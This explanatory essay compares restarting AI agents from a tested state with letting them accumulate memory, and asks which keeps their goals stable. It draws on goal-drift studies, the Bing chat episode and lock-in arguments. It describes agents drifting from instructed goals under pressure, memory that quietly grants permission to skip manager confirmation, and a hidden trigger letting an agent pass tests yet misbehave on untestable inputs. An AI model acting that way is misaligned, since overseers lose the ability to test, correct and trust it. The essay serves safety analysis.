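# Restarting AI Agents from a Fixed State or Letting Them Accumulate Memory: Which Keeps Their Goals Stable

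## What an AI agent can carry from one task to the next

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and ordinary software carries them out, such as searching a database, writing a file, sending an email or placing an order. Developers can start the agent afresh for every task, with the same model, instructions and tools, and discard whatever it accumulated. Or they can let it keep notes and other records, so that earlier tasks affect later ones. Fresh starts seem to protect an agent's goals from shifting, while accumulated records make the agent more capable and give it a continuous history. Choosing between them is hard partly because information from past tasks can remain in several places, and clearing one doesn't clear the others.

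### The model and its context

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns probabilities for the next token. Repeating this step produces an answer. The function's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes and that normally stay the same while people use the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the model as $f_\theta$: tokens → tokens, where $\theta$ is the weights. The function has no persistent state, so each call begins exactly where the first one did.

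A chatbot seems to remember what the user typed two minutes ago because the surrounding software sends the whole conversation again at every turn. *Using the Messages API* tells programmers who build on Anthropic's Claude models to send the full history each time. It also lets them include earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and the model has no record of its own to check them against. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent and stateless. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI can keep it under a lasting identifier, and Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. This mainly changes who keeps the text. When a request only points to an earlier response, OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input.

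The text that reaches the model in one call is its context, and the context window is the limit on how long that text can be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* divides the space like this:

$$C \ge S + M + T + H + R$$

Here $C$ is the size of the window, $S$ the standing instructions, $M$ anything the software loads from memory, $T$ the descriptions of the tools, $H$ the history so far and $R$ the room for a reply. $H$ grows at every step while $C$ stays fixed, so a long task eventually overflows the window. The run can stop there, or the software can replace the history with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tries a milder method, in which the program keeps the complete record but uses fixed rules to shorten old tool results in what it sends to the model. The record then differs from the context, and only what is in the context can affect the next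 action.

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop. As *Memorix* (2026) describes it, the model writes a request for a tool instead of an answer, and the surrounding software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. So even an agent with no long-term memory accumulates a history within a single run. In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, Mason (2026) found that across 857 production sessions, the model reprocessed stale tool results a median of about 84 times.

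Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates authority as one system, because a change in the available commands or the form of the feedback can change results even when the weights stay the same. A fixed starting point therefore has to cover more than the model. An agent's sealed configuration is its complete, unchanging starting state (weights, instructions, tools, software and settings). An episode is one bounded run from that state, and a reset discards everything the agent has accumulated and returns it to that state. In a stateless deployment, every episode starts from the same sealed configuration and no agent memory survives. A persistent agent carries over notes, skills or weights from one episode to the next.

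### One purchasing agent, run both ways

Suppose a company that repairs lifts sets up a purchasing agent. Its instructions are to buy safe parts at a fair price. Its tools let it search suppliers' catalogues, exchange emails with sellers and place orders. A manager must confirm any order above a set amount.

In the stateless version, every request opens a new episode. The agent receives the request (forty brake pads by Thursday), compares certificates and prices, places the order and stops. The harness then deletes the working context, so the agent that handles the next request an hour later has no record of the brake pads.

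The persistent version has the same weights and instructions, plus a notes file that it reads at the start of each episode and edits at the end. After a few months, the file might record that one seller's certificates had expired, that another seller answers emails within minutes, that the workshop foreman complained about a late delivery, and that the manager always approves orders from a certain firm. Some of these notes are plain facts and others are close to being instructions, but the file doesn't mark which are which. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, describes a very similar case in which a user's preference for fast checkout, built up over many exchanges, turns into permission to skip confirmation on a purchase without anyone deciding that it should.

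Commercial products already offer both restarting from a fixed state and accumulating memory. In the system that Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents, a session starts with a fresh context by default and loses its state when it ends. A developer can attach a memory store, a collection of text files that the agent accesses with its ordinary file tools. The agent can write to the store by default, but the developer can make it read-only. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar feature for developers who run their own software. A read-only store is almost part of the sealed configuration, as long as nobody edits it between sessions.

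### Where the past can live

An agent can carry more than notes from one task to the next. Zhu and Cai distinguish six things that can persist: the conversation, a task that can pause and resume, remembered episodes, skills, the environment, and authority. The table below uses their categories but groups unfinished tasks with notes, since both are stored text, and adds changes to the model's weights.

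| Where state lives | In the purchasing agent | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | This morning's emails and search results | End the episode |
| Stored notes | The file on sellers, the list of open orders | Delete the file and any summaries of it |
| Learned skills | A script that fills in one seller's order form | Delete the script or go back to an older version |
| Changed weights | Further training on last quarter's orders | Restore the saved weights |
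| Permissions and accounts | A login to a seller's site, a raised spending limit | Revoke them with whoever granted them |
| The outside world | Delivered parts, a signed contract | Often impossible |

An agent can carry memories, skills or permissions from one task to the next without carrying the others, and Zhu and Cai give this as the reason to report each separately. In Generative Agents, a simulation of 25 characters in a small town, each character kept a stream of memories and reflections. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, kept a growing library of working code. Neither system gained lasting permission to act for anyone by doing so. Conversely, an agent with no notes can hold a standing login and keep changing live systems after the company's policy has changed. Wiping its memory does not revoke the login. Ding and colleagues also argue for a broader category than "memory", since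 a half-finished purchase, a lapsed consent and a calendar trigger about to fire all affect what an agent does next, though people would not normally call them memories.

Changed weights come from a different line of research. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, cover methods that let a system go on learning after its release. They write the learning step as

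$$\phi^{+} = \text{Update}(\phi;\, \mathcal{D}_{te},\, \mathcal{F}_{te})$$

where $\phi$ is whatever the system may rewrite, $\mathcal{D}_{te}$ the inputs it meets in use and $\mathcal{F}_{te}$ any feedback from users, tools or the environment. The writable part can be all the weights, a few of them, a small add-on module or an external memory. Niu and colleagues leave out the temporary numbers that every model computes on the way to an answer, unless the system deliberately saves or optimises them. In this formula a notes file and a retrained set of weights occupy the same slot. For a manager who wants to know what changed, they are very different, since anyone can open the notes file and read it.

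### How long it stays there

Niu and colleagues distinguish episodic from continual persistence. Under episodic persistence, a system keeps its updated state for a bounded unit of use and then restores the original. Some methods restore it after a single input, others after an editing session, and others only when the kind of data changes. Restoring more often stops errors from spreading but lets the system reuse less of what it has learned. Under continual persistence, the system carries its updated state forward so that later predictions or actions can draw on earlier experience.

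Saying that an agent resets doesn't specify how long it runs between resets. A purchasing agent that resets after every order and one that resets every quarter are both episodic, but the second has three months to pick up habits.

Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" when its behaviour depends on state it accumulated before the present moment, beyond the current prompt or task. Running time doesn't matter, so an agent that runs once a day and reads its old notes qualifies, while one that handles requests around the clock but clears everything between them does not. The definition also requires that the agent can use the state for later action, so a notes file that no later episode opens does not make an agent always-on.

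### Notation

Number the episodes $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Let $c$ be the sealed configuration, $x_t$ everything that reaches the agent from outside during episode $t$ (the request, the catalogue pages, the sellers' emails) and $a_t$ the actions it takes. A stateless run is then

$$a_t \sim \pi(c, x_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that maps every possible input history to actions or to probabilities of actions, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". The model usually samples its output, so two episodes with identical inputs can end in different orders even though the probabilities are the same. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) uses the same form for each step within an episode, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$, where $t$ counts steps and $s_t$ holds the query, the agent's past actions and the responses to them.

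A persistent run needs a memory $m_t$ and a rule $U$ that updates it:

$$a_t \sim \pi(c, m_t, x_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = U(m_t, x_t, a_t)$$

In many systems the model itself does part of the work of $U$, because it decides what to write down. The configuration $c$ never changes. The effective policy, meaning the way the agent responds to a given request at a given time, does:

$$\pi_t(x) = \pi(c, m_t, x)$$

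Suppose the purchasing agent sends 98 out of 100 large orders to the manager when its notes file is empty, and 60 when it has the notes it gathered by June, with the same weights in both cases.

We can also describe the persistent agent as applying a single unchanging rule to an ever longer history, since $m_t$ results from the starting memory and everything that has happened since. Both descriptions are correct. Under this one, nothing about the agent changed between January and June, though that will do little to reassure the manager. If $U$ also rewrites weights, part of $\theta$ moves from $c$ into $m_t$, and the unchanging rule has to include the procedure that does the rewriting.

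### Frozen weights, memory resets and short-sighted agents

Discussions of restarting often confuse three properties of an agent: its weights are frozen, its memory resets, and it pursues only the reward available in the current episode. An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two. Reward is the score that training or an operator assigns to behaviour.

Suppose the persistent purchasing agent accepts a poor price in March to secure a discount in May and keeps track of the deal in its notes. Its weights are frozen, its memory does not reset, and its aims extend well past the current order. Now suppose instead that the company wipes the notes after every order but retrains the model each month on the logs, and that the model works to lower the yearly bill. Here the memory resets, but the weights change and the aim is long-range. Niu and colleagues class this sort of retraining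 as a separate offline process rather than learning in use, but it still carries the past into the next version of the agent. A third agent might keep its notes and update its weights daily, yet still pick whichever action scores best on the current order, using its memory only to raise that score.

The most important distinction is between resetting an agent's memory and giving it short-sighted goals. A reset limits what the agent knows about other episodes, but not what it tries to bring about after the current episode ends. A stateless purchasing agent could sign a three-year supply contract because it aims for a low bill three years from now, even though it won't remember the signing in any later episode.

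### Goals and goal drift

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether advanced AI could hold an institution to fixed values over very long periods. It defines an AI system as optimising for a goal when the system systematically picks actions that are good at achieving that goal. Such a system can still act badly by the goal's standard, but only through accidental mistakes, never by optimising against the institution it serves. The definition also requires the system to be at least as good at pursuing the goal as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human. That requirement suits the paper's subject, but an ordinary purchasing agent can have a goal without meeting it. Without the competence requirement, a goal is an outcome that an agent systematically picks actions to bring about across varied situations.

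This definition describes the agent's conduct and takes no position on whether the agent has wishes or feelings. It also separates the goal from the instructions. The words "buy safe parts at a fair price" are part of $c$, and the goal is whatever the agent's orders systematically bring about. The situations must vary because, as long as certified parts happen to be the cheapest, nobody can tell from the orders whether the agent pursues safety or low prices until the two conflict.

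Goal drift is a change over time in an agent's goals that its designers did not intend and that is not just a sensible response to new facts. The purchasing agent would have drifted if, by June, it gave nearly all the work to the seller who answers quickest, had stopped comparing prices, and kept doing this even when a cheaper certified part was easy to see. This could happen without any change to its instructions. Dropping a seller after a safety recall would not be drift, because the agent would be pursuing the same goal with new information, and ordering the wrong thread size would be a mistake rather than a change in goals.

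Finnveden and colleagues explain why learning might have this effect. To be useful, an agent has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. It could do this without changing its goals if they sat in a separate component, such as an explicit function that scores outcomes. But humans seem to store their values across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI systems do the same, it is hard to be confident that new experience would never shift their values. The purchasing agent's notes file has a crude version of this problem. The line "The quick seller is reliable, no need to check certificates" records an observation and also changes how the agent buys. One could test for drift by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same facts and checking whether it places the same orders, but someone would first have to decide which lines of the file are facts, and that is not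 obvious for a line like this one.

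## The argument for restarting agents from a tested state

If a manager restarts the purchasing agent after every order, the agent keeps no notes, so the manager never has to sort them into facts and instructions. Carl Shulman made the case for restarting in 2010, before language-model agents existed. He was writing about simulated human brains, and later writers applied the argument to AI systems.

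### Copies of an emulated mind

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered programs that would imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An owner could copy such an emulation, save its state at any moment and delete it. Shulman first applied these abilities to productivity. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored, so the owner would save the emulation at its best, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so.

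The same routine lets the owner know the workers' motives. All copies of a saved state begin with the same loyalties, so the owner can learn what the other copies are like by putting some through psychological tests and staged situations and watching their software run. Copies left running might change their values as their experiences diverged, so Shulman proposed that each copy consent to deletion after a limited time, before this could happen.

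Shulman concluded that one saved state, copied billions of times, could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with a fresh copy replacing each worker after a short time. Because restarting preserves whatever loyalties the saved state has, such a government could uphold a liberal constitution or be a permanent tyranny. He also suggested that rival countries could admit each other's arms inspectors if the inspectors regularly reverted to saved states, since they would then forget what they had seen and could not use it to help an attack.

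### What error correction leaves open

Shulman later co-wrote "AGI and Lock-in". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. For an institution that wants to keep its values fixed for millions of years, storing them is the easy part. A computer can keep several copies of every digit and use the value that most copies share. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each part several times on different hardware.

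Finnveden and colleagues point out that this guarantees only correct storage and execution, so it doesn't prevent changes that come from processing data correctly. The purchasing agent's software could preserve the line about the quick seller's certificates perfectly for a thousand years, and the agent would keep skipping the certificates. They consider changes in an agent's concepts especially hard to handle. Most goals refer to other concepts, so if an agent's idea of a "safe part" shifts as it learns, its goal shifts too, even if the wording stays the same.

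Finnveden and colleagues propose giving less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to systems that remain close to their original state. This is easy with software, since an operator can restore a digital mind to an earlier version at will. Frequent resets give the agent less time to stray and let testers concentrate on shorter inputs. But Finnveden and colleagues also say that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with competent action, so they reserve frequent resets for tasks that need little background and have fresher systems supervise the longer tasks.

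They conclude that an institution could, more likely than not, remove almost all internal drift if it wanted to. But the institution they have in mind faces no serious competitors, so it can use slow and wasteful methods and even stop investigating philosophy or new technology if these threaten its values. A firm that repairs lifts has to match its competitors' prices, so the argument applies to it only to the extent that restarts are cheap.

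### Bounded services in place of lasting agents

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a similar design for a different reason. He wanted to use very capable AI without creating an agent that knows a great deal about the world and makes long-range plans. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he observed that a problem-solving system's tasks may reveal a lot about the outside world, but the system need not carry that information into its next task. Its operators can restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. A looser version would let it keep only compact results, such as a proved theorem or a circuit design.

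*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends this idea to advanced AI in general, describing it as a large collection of services that each do a bounded job and stop. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, Drexler described a service as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Developers would still improve the services, but in a separate process. Digital memory makes this separation clean, because a system can do a task without writing anything to the memory that later tasks will read.

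Besides restarting services, Drexler proposes giving each one an objective bounded in space, time and scope. Distant effects then add nothing to the objective's value, so the system has no reason to gather resources or preserve itself to bring them about. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much intelligence it applies to the task. The bounds matter because a reset alone doesn't shorten an agent's aims, as in the example of the stateless purchasing agent that signs a three-year contract. In Drexler's proposal, developers keep aims short by rewarding the system for doing the task and penalizing it for resource use and side effects.

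He also expected this pressure to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, so that an efficient translator would never plan a vehicle's route. But in commercial AI, a single set of weights now translates, writes code and plans routes, and developers turn it into a "service" mostly by giving it instructions and tools. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) still holds that lasting drives are optional in AI, and that knowledge can continue from one version to the next without a continuing self. He adds that language models learn patterns of human ambition and self-preservation from their training text, and can apply them when the context brings them out. Every copy of a sealed configuration built on such a model contains those patterns.

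### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for restarting runs as follows.

1. All copies of one saved state start with the same dispositions.
2. Tests of that state therefore apply to every copy.
3. A short episode gives a copy little chance to change.
4. Any change that does occur ends with the episode.

If all this holds, an agent that behaves well in its tests will go on behaving well as long as its operators keep restarting it.

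**Shared dispositions.** Every restarted episode draws its actions from $\pi(c, x_t)$ with the same $c$, so all copies respond to a given request with the same probabilities. For software this is true almost by definition, as long as $c$ is complete. A company that rents its model without fixing the version may be running a different model next month under the same name.

Identical copies can still have conflicting goals. People's goals are partly about themselves, so Finnveden and colleagues expect that two copies of one human brain could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. Two copies of the purchasing agent told to "keep your own spending below last month's" might likewise push costs onto each other.

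Copies of an agent also share its faults. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the same task to several very similar systems, much as some militaries require two operators to launch a nuclear weapon. This catches random lapses, because two systems rarely lapse at once. But if the purchasing agent misreads a certain kind of certificate, five copies of it will agree on the same misreading.

Test results for an agent that restarts from a fixed state apply to every later episode, because each one begins from the state that was tested. Suppose a tester draws 300 requests at random from those the agent is likely to meet, and the agent handles all of them properly. A fault that affects 1% of requests would go undetected with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. For an agent that keeps its notes between episodes, the same result covers only the version with an empty notes file. Reaching equal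 confidence after each of 1,000 episodes would take 300,000 tests.

Some evidence suggests that this difference matters in practice. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes long-lived agents that became less reliable across sessions because their memory had changed, even though their weights stayed frozen. The benchmark measured reliability rather than goals, but for both, a good score for a model without accumulated memory is weak evidence about the same model with six months of notes.

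*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for test results that no longer apply. It names three recurring causes: changes in memory or retrieved material, changes in tools, and changes in the environment or workload. Restarting addresses the first. But if a seller switches from prices per item to prices per box, last month's tests can still become obsolete, even though no one has altered the agent.

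Testers cannot try every long input, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. If each email from a seller can be one of 20 relevant kinds, an exchange of five emails has 3.2 million possible sequences and an exchange of ten has about 10 trillion. Shorter episodes therefore make testing more informative, though testers can still try only a sample of them. Simulating even one input that unfolds over months also takes a lot of resources.

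Other inputs are short but hard to produce. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the factors of a large semiprime, a number made by multiplying two primes. If nobody knows the factors of a published semiprime, testers can't include them in a test. The agent could still recognise them immediately by multiplying, so a badly disposed agent could behave well on everything else and misbehave only when they appeared. A valid digital signature would also work, since anyone can check it but only the key holder can create it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that changed behaviour can stay hidden until a matching context arrives. Restarting doesn't help with this kind of hidden trigger, because each fresh copy has it too.

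For inputs that no one can test, Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the agent when they turn up and using transparency methods, which read a system's internal computations directly. They admit they are very uncertain how readable advanced systems will be. They also argue that an agent could rarely tell a test from real use, because testers at least as capable as the agent would notice any clue it could. That seems reasonable for an institution made up of copies of one system, but a lift company can't count on it if the model it tests is much better than its staff at spotting inconsistencies.

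Tests of a restarted agent should last as long as its longest episode, because many agents that do well in brief tests do worse in long runs. Most of the models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) performed extremely well on fixed, single-turn tests, yet many proved vulnerable when pressure built up over a long context. If the company tests the purchasing agent only on ten-minute orders, it hasn't tested how the agent will behave in a three-day negotiation.

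Things other than time also change minds. Finnveden and colleagues list new information and new arguments among the causes of shifts in human values, and one email can contain both. Resetting the agent every hour doesn't protect it during the hour in which the email arrives.

Some jobs also don't fit in a short episode. For these, Shulman proposed that the owner let the emulation learn what the job requires, save a new snapshot, and run brief copies from that. The new snapshot contains whatever the learning changed, so it should be tested too. If every long job needs its own test, this loses most of the savings from testing a single state.

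Restarting an agent is meant to keep changes from carrying over to the next run. An operator can easily delete a context window, but other changes are harder to clear, even for a researcher who wants a clean start. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents on mobile devices, where a full reset takes several minutes, so after each episode the software only returns to the home screen. Changes to files and the clipboard can persist. The researchers run periodic hard resets, but social media posts are stored outside the device and can't be reverted locally.

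Operators can also pass changes on deliberately. In Shulman's scenario, the owner trains many copies in different ways, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. Drexler's services improve through new releases. In both cases, restarting gives operators control over when change happens, because the configuration changes only at a release and someone can test the new version before deployment.

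### The arithmetic of drift

A simple calculation shows how much the last premise matters. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of drifting in each episode and runs for 1,000 episodes. A persistent agent never recovers once it has drifted, while a restarted agent returns to its original state at the end of each episode.

With $p$ for the chance of drift in an episode, the probability that the persistent agent has drifted by the end of episode $t$ is

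$$1-(1-p)^t$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $t = 1{,}000$ this is about 63%. To find how many episodes it spends in the drifted state on average, add up this probability over all $N$ episodes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p)^t\right] = N-\frac{(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}{p}$$

With the same numbers, the result is about 368 episodes, compared with $Np$, or one episode, for the restarted agent. The two agents are equally likely to drift in any given episode while in their original state, and the whole difference comes from how long the drift lasts.

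Less frequent resets fall in between:

| The agent resets | Average number of drifted episodes in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| After every episode | 1 |
| Every 10 episodes | 5.5 |
| Every 100 episodes | 49 |
| Never | 368 |

The purchasing agent can get most of the benefit without a reset after every order. If it is reset after every ten orders, it avoids more than 98% of the drifted episodes it would otherwise have.

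The average of 368 drifted episodes depends heavily on the assumption that the agent never recovers. If a drifted persistent agent instead has a 5% chance per episode of returning to its proper goal, perhaps because the manager notices and corrects the notes, the average falls to about 19. However, a return counts as recovery only if it lasts. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), which defines drift within a single run, allows for an agent that goes back to proper steps for a while and then strays again. For example, the agent may make a correct query while pursuing an attacker's aim that happens to overlap with the real task. Such an agent hasn't recovered, and its correct steps could make the drift harder to notice.

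A fixed chance per episode is also only one way to model drift. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), Lam and colleagues model drift as diffusion, a long series of small random shifts, none of them visibly anomalous. Their simulations showed marked divergence after about 1,000 interactions, though the survey gives that figure only as an order of magnitude. An episode can contain dozens of interactions, so an agent could reach 1,000 in a few weeks.

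Resets look even better on this model. Suppose each episode moves the agent a random amount in either direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager would object to its conduct at a distance of 20 from its starting point. After 100 episodes, about 5% of persistent agents are past that distance, and after 1,000, about 53% are. A restarted agent moves only once before returning to its starting point, so it almost never gets that far.

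### When the fault is in the starting state

Both calculations assume that an agent starts well and then drifts at random. Suppose instead that the sealed configuration contains a flaw that 1% of inputs trigger. The purchasing agent might, for instance, accept any certificate that has a second page. The restarted agent will make this mistake in about ten of every thousand episodes indefinitely, because it remembers nothing from earlier orders. A persistent agent might make the mistake once, hear about it from the foreman, write the correction in its notes and not repeat it.

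The choice depends on how often the persistent agent drifts and how quickly it recovers. Over 1,000 episodes, the restarted agent has about 11 bad ones, ten from the flaw and one from drift. The persistent agent has one from the flaw, plus those from drift. If it never recovers from drift, its total is about 369, and it does better than the restarted agent only if its chance of drifting is below roughly one in 55,000 per episode. If it recovers after about ten episodes on average, both agents have about 11 bad episodes. Memory is therefore the better choice if drift is rare and people catch it quickly, and restarts are better if drift goes unnoticed. These numbers are invented, and reliable estimates of the drift and recovery rates would do more to settle the question than further argument.

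The comparison is a little unfair to restarting, since people can correct a sealed configuration too. If the company's developers hear about the certificates and need 200 episodes to write a fix and test it before any copy uses it, the flaw causes about two more mistakes and then stops. A correction in the agent's own notes takes effect immediately and without a test, just as the line about the quick seller did.

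On the other hand, a flaw in a sealed configuration affects every copy at once. If a thousand workshops use the same agent, a new style of certificate will deceive all of them in the same week, while persistent agents with different histories would probably not all fail together. Testing removes common flaws most easily. A set of 300 random tests has a 95% chance of exposing a flaw that affects 1% of inputs, but only a 0.3% chance of exposing one that affects one input in 100,000. The remaining flaws are therefore mostly rare ones, or common ones triggered by inputs that the testers didn't think to include.

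### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), a reply to Shulman's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether brief copies of a single version would be worth having. Hanson had been writing about brain emulations since the 1990s. Two of his objections bear directly on restarting.

He argued that a single central mind that permits only brief copies of itself "can suffer from greatly reduced innovation". Copies that work on different tasks adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge these adaptations into one mind. The version that does best on average may then be much worse at each task than a copy that specialized in it.

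Drexler's account of pooled learning answers part of this objection. A manufacturer of self-driving cars collects experience from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it out, so the cars don't have to learn individually. A fleet of $N$ cars gathers a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one car would need, and if the manufacturer promptly corrects each new error, any one car's chance of being the one to encounter it is at most about $1/N$. A thousand purchasing agents could improve faster this way than one agent with a notes file, and each could still restart after every order.

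However, pooling works best when the copies do similar work, and Hanson's point was about copies whose work differs. A new release can teach every workshop's agent to read a new kind of certificate, but it is a poor way to teach one agent that one foreman hates late deliveries. For differing tasks, Drexler proposes a range of specialists rather than one version for everything. Finnveden and colleagues suggest finding the smallest change that gives a trusted system a required skill, then testing the result. Both approaches are workable, but more specialists require more testing.

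Hanson didn't object to short-lived copies in general. In a note he added to the reply, he agreed that all the workers doing a certain range of tasks would naturally be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and that they would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. He doubted only that this would extend to coordination on a much larger scale. In *The Age of Em*, his later book about a society of emulations, most emulations are temporary copies deleted after a short task. So he and Shulman disagree mainly about how many different templates there would be and how far shared values would reach, and much less about restarting each template.

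The other objection is that values may not separate cleanly from the rest of a mind. Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small, fixed file that every part of a large system could share using almost no resources. If values are instead spread through the whole mind, parts that adapt to different circumstances may change their values in the process, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

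This is a good objection to the hope of many different specialists with identical values, but it has less force against restarting. An operator who restores the entire saved state restores the values with it, without needing to know where they are. If values sat in a separate file, the operator could protect only that file and let the agent learn freely, so a complete reset has an advantage precisely when Hanson is right that values aren't stored separately. But in that case a reset also has a serious drawback, because no one can discard the changed values and be sure of keeping the new skills.

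Hanson also thought that shared values mattered less than Shulman supposed, because property rights, contracts and trade already let people cooperate without them. The purchasing agent's spending limit also works without relying on shared values, since the manager sees every order above the limit whether or not the agent's goals have changed. A company therefore gains less by restarting an agent that can do less without approval.

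## How goals shift within one long run

Restarting an agent between jobs doesn't keep its goals from shifting during a job. Over a three-day negotiation, the purchasing agent may accumulate hundreds of emails, catalogue pages and its own replies, and this history can change how it acts just as a notes file can.

Microsoft ran into this problem in February 2023, soon after it opened its Bing chatbot to early users. According to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, the chatbot told one user "you're not happily married" and insisted to another that the year was still 2022. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke answers outside its intended tone. On 17 February, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting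 each question and its reply as one turn. At the end of each session, users cleared the context by clicking a broom icon. The cap had little effect on most people, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns. Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60 a few days later (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*).

The cap limited the length of chats, but other things change as a chat gets longer. The designers' instructions make up a smaller share of what the model reads, and the model's own earlier output makes up a larger share. If the chat goes on long enough, the software also has to drop some of the text.

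### Measuring a shift

One can detect a shift by putting the same question to a fresh copy of the agent and to a copy in the middle of a run. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) formalises this comparison for what a model states and for what it does:

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, h), \qquad p(a \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(a \mid x, h)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the stated answer, $a$ the chosen action, $\varnothing$ an empty history and $h$ the accumulated one. A belief shift is a change in either distribution. The paper separates histories in which another agent tries to persuade the model from those that build up while it reads or does research. The purchasing agent meets the first kind in sellers' emails and the second in catalogue pages. Testers need to check its answers and actions separately, because it could keep answering that safety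 comes first while ordering uncertified pads.

### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent managed the portfolio, and its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. At each step, representing one quarter, it received new prices and could buy or sell shares. Some shares served its goal and others served a competing one, such as profit.

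In the pressure test, the agent also received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, news of rival funds doing well and distracting technical questions. If it strayed, it received articles praising its new strategy. No message told it directly to change its goal. Arike and colleagues scored each run by comparing it with a run free of pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

$\phi_b$ is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that serve its goal in the run without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the same fraction under pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its budget this way without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

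The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds for each condition. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit and the pressure favoured lower emissions, drift scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, with scores above 0.9. With the goals reversed, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding that profit, or emissions, was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

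The formula slightly inflates the scores because it sets negative differences to zero before averaging. An agent whose investments landed, by chance, ten points above the comparison run half the time and ten points below it the other half would score 0.05, which is far too small to explain the results.

In a second test, closer to an ordinary assignment, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit until the fund met a set target and then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it was a little slow to sell shares that no longer fit its goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, even without pressure. Across the models, failing to sell old holdings was a bigger problem than buying the wrong ones. The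 purchasing agent could fail in a similar way if a manager told it to stock up from the quick seller until the warehouse was full and then go back to comparing prices.

In the version of this test that added pressure, the agents' stated goals largely matched their behavior. When asked at the end what goal it was pursuing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs.

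These models are now old, and Arike and colleagues warned that their simulation was too easy to compare later ones. Newer models seem to follow a rule reliably while it stays in their context. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and none broke a rule that was still there. But Chen's histories were thousands of tokens long, not a hundred thousand, and many of the 2026 models in *Inherited Goal Drift* still drifted from their goals when pressure built up over a long context.

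### How early instructions lose influence

A language model produces each token using weighted combinations of the earlier tokens in its context. The weights in each combination add up to one, so any weight given to new tokens leaves less for the instructions. A 100-token instruction makes up 5% of a 2,000-token context and 0.1% of a 100,000-token one. If the model weighted all tokens equally, the instruction's total weight would fall fiftyfold.

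Models don't weight tokens equally, though, and a good one can pick out a relevant sentence from a very long text. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 7,000 made-up drug measurements into Claude Sonnet 4.5's context, filling 97.5% of the window. The model answered every question about individual measurements correctly. Looking up a measurement is easier than obeying a standing rule, however, because the question indicates which text the model needs, whereas a seller who offers a discount doesn't mention the rule about certificates.

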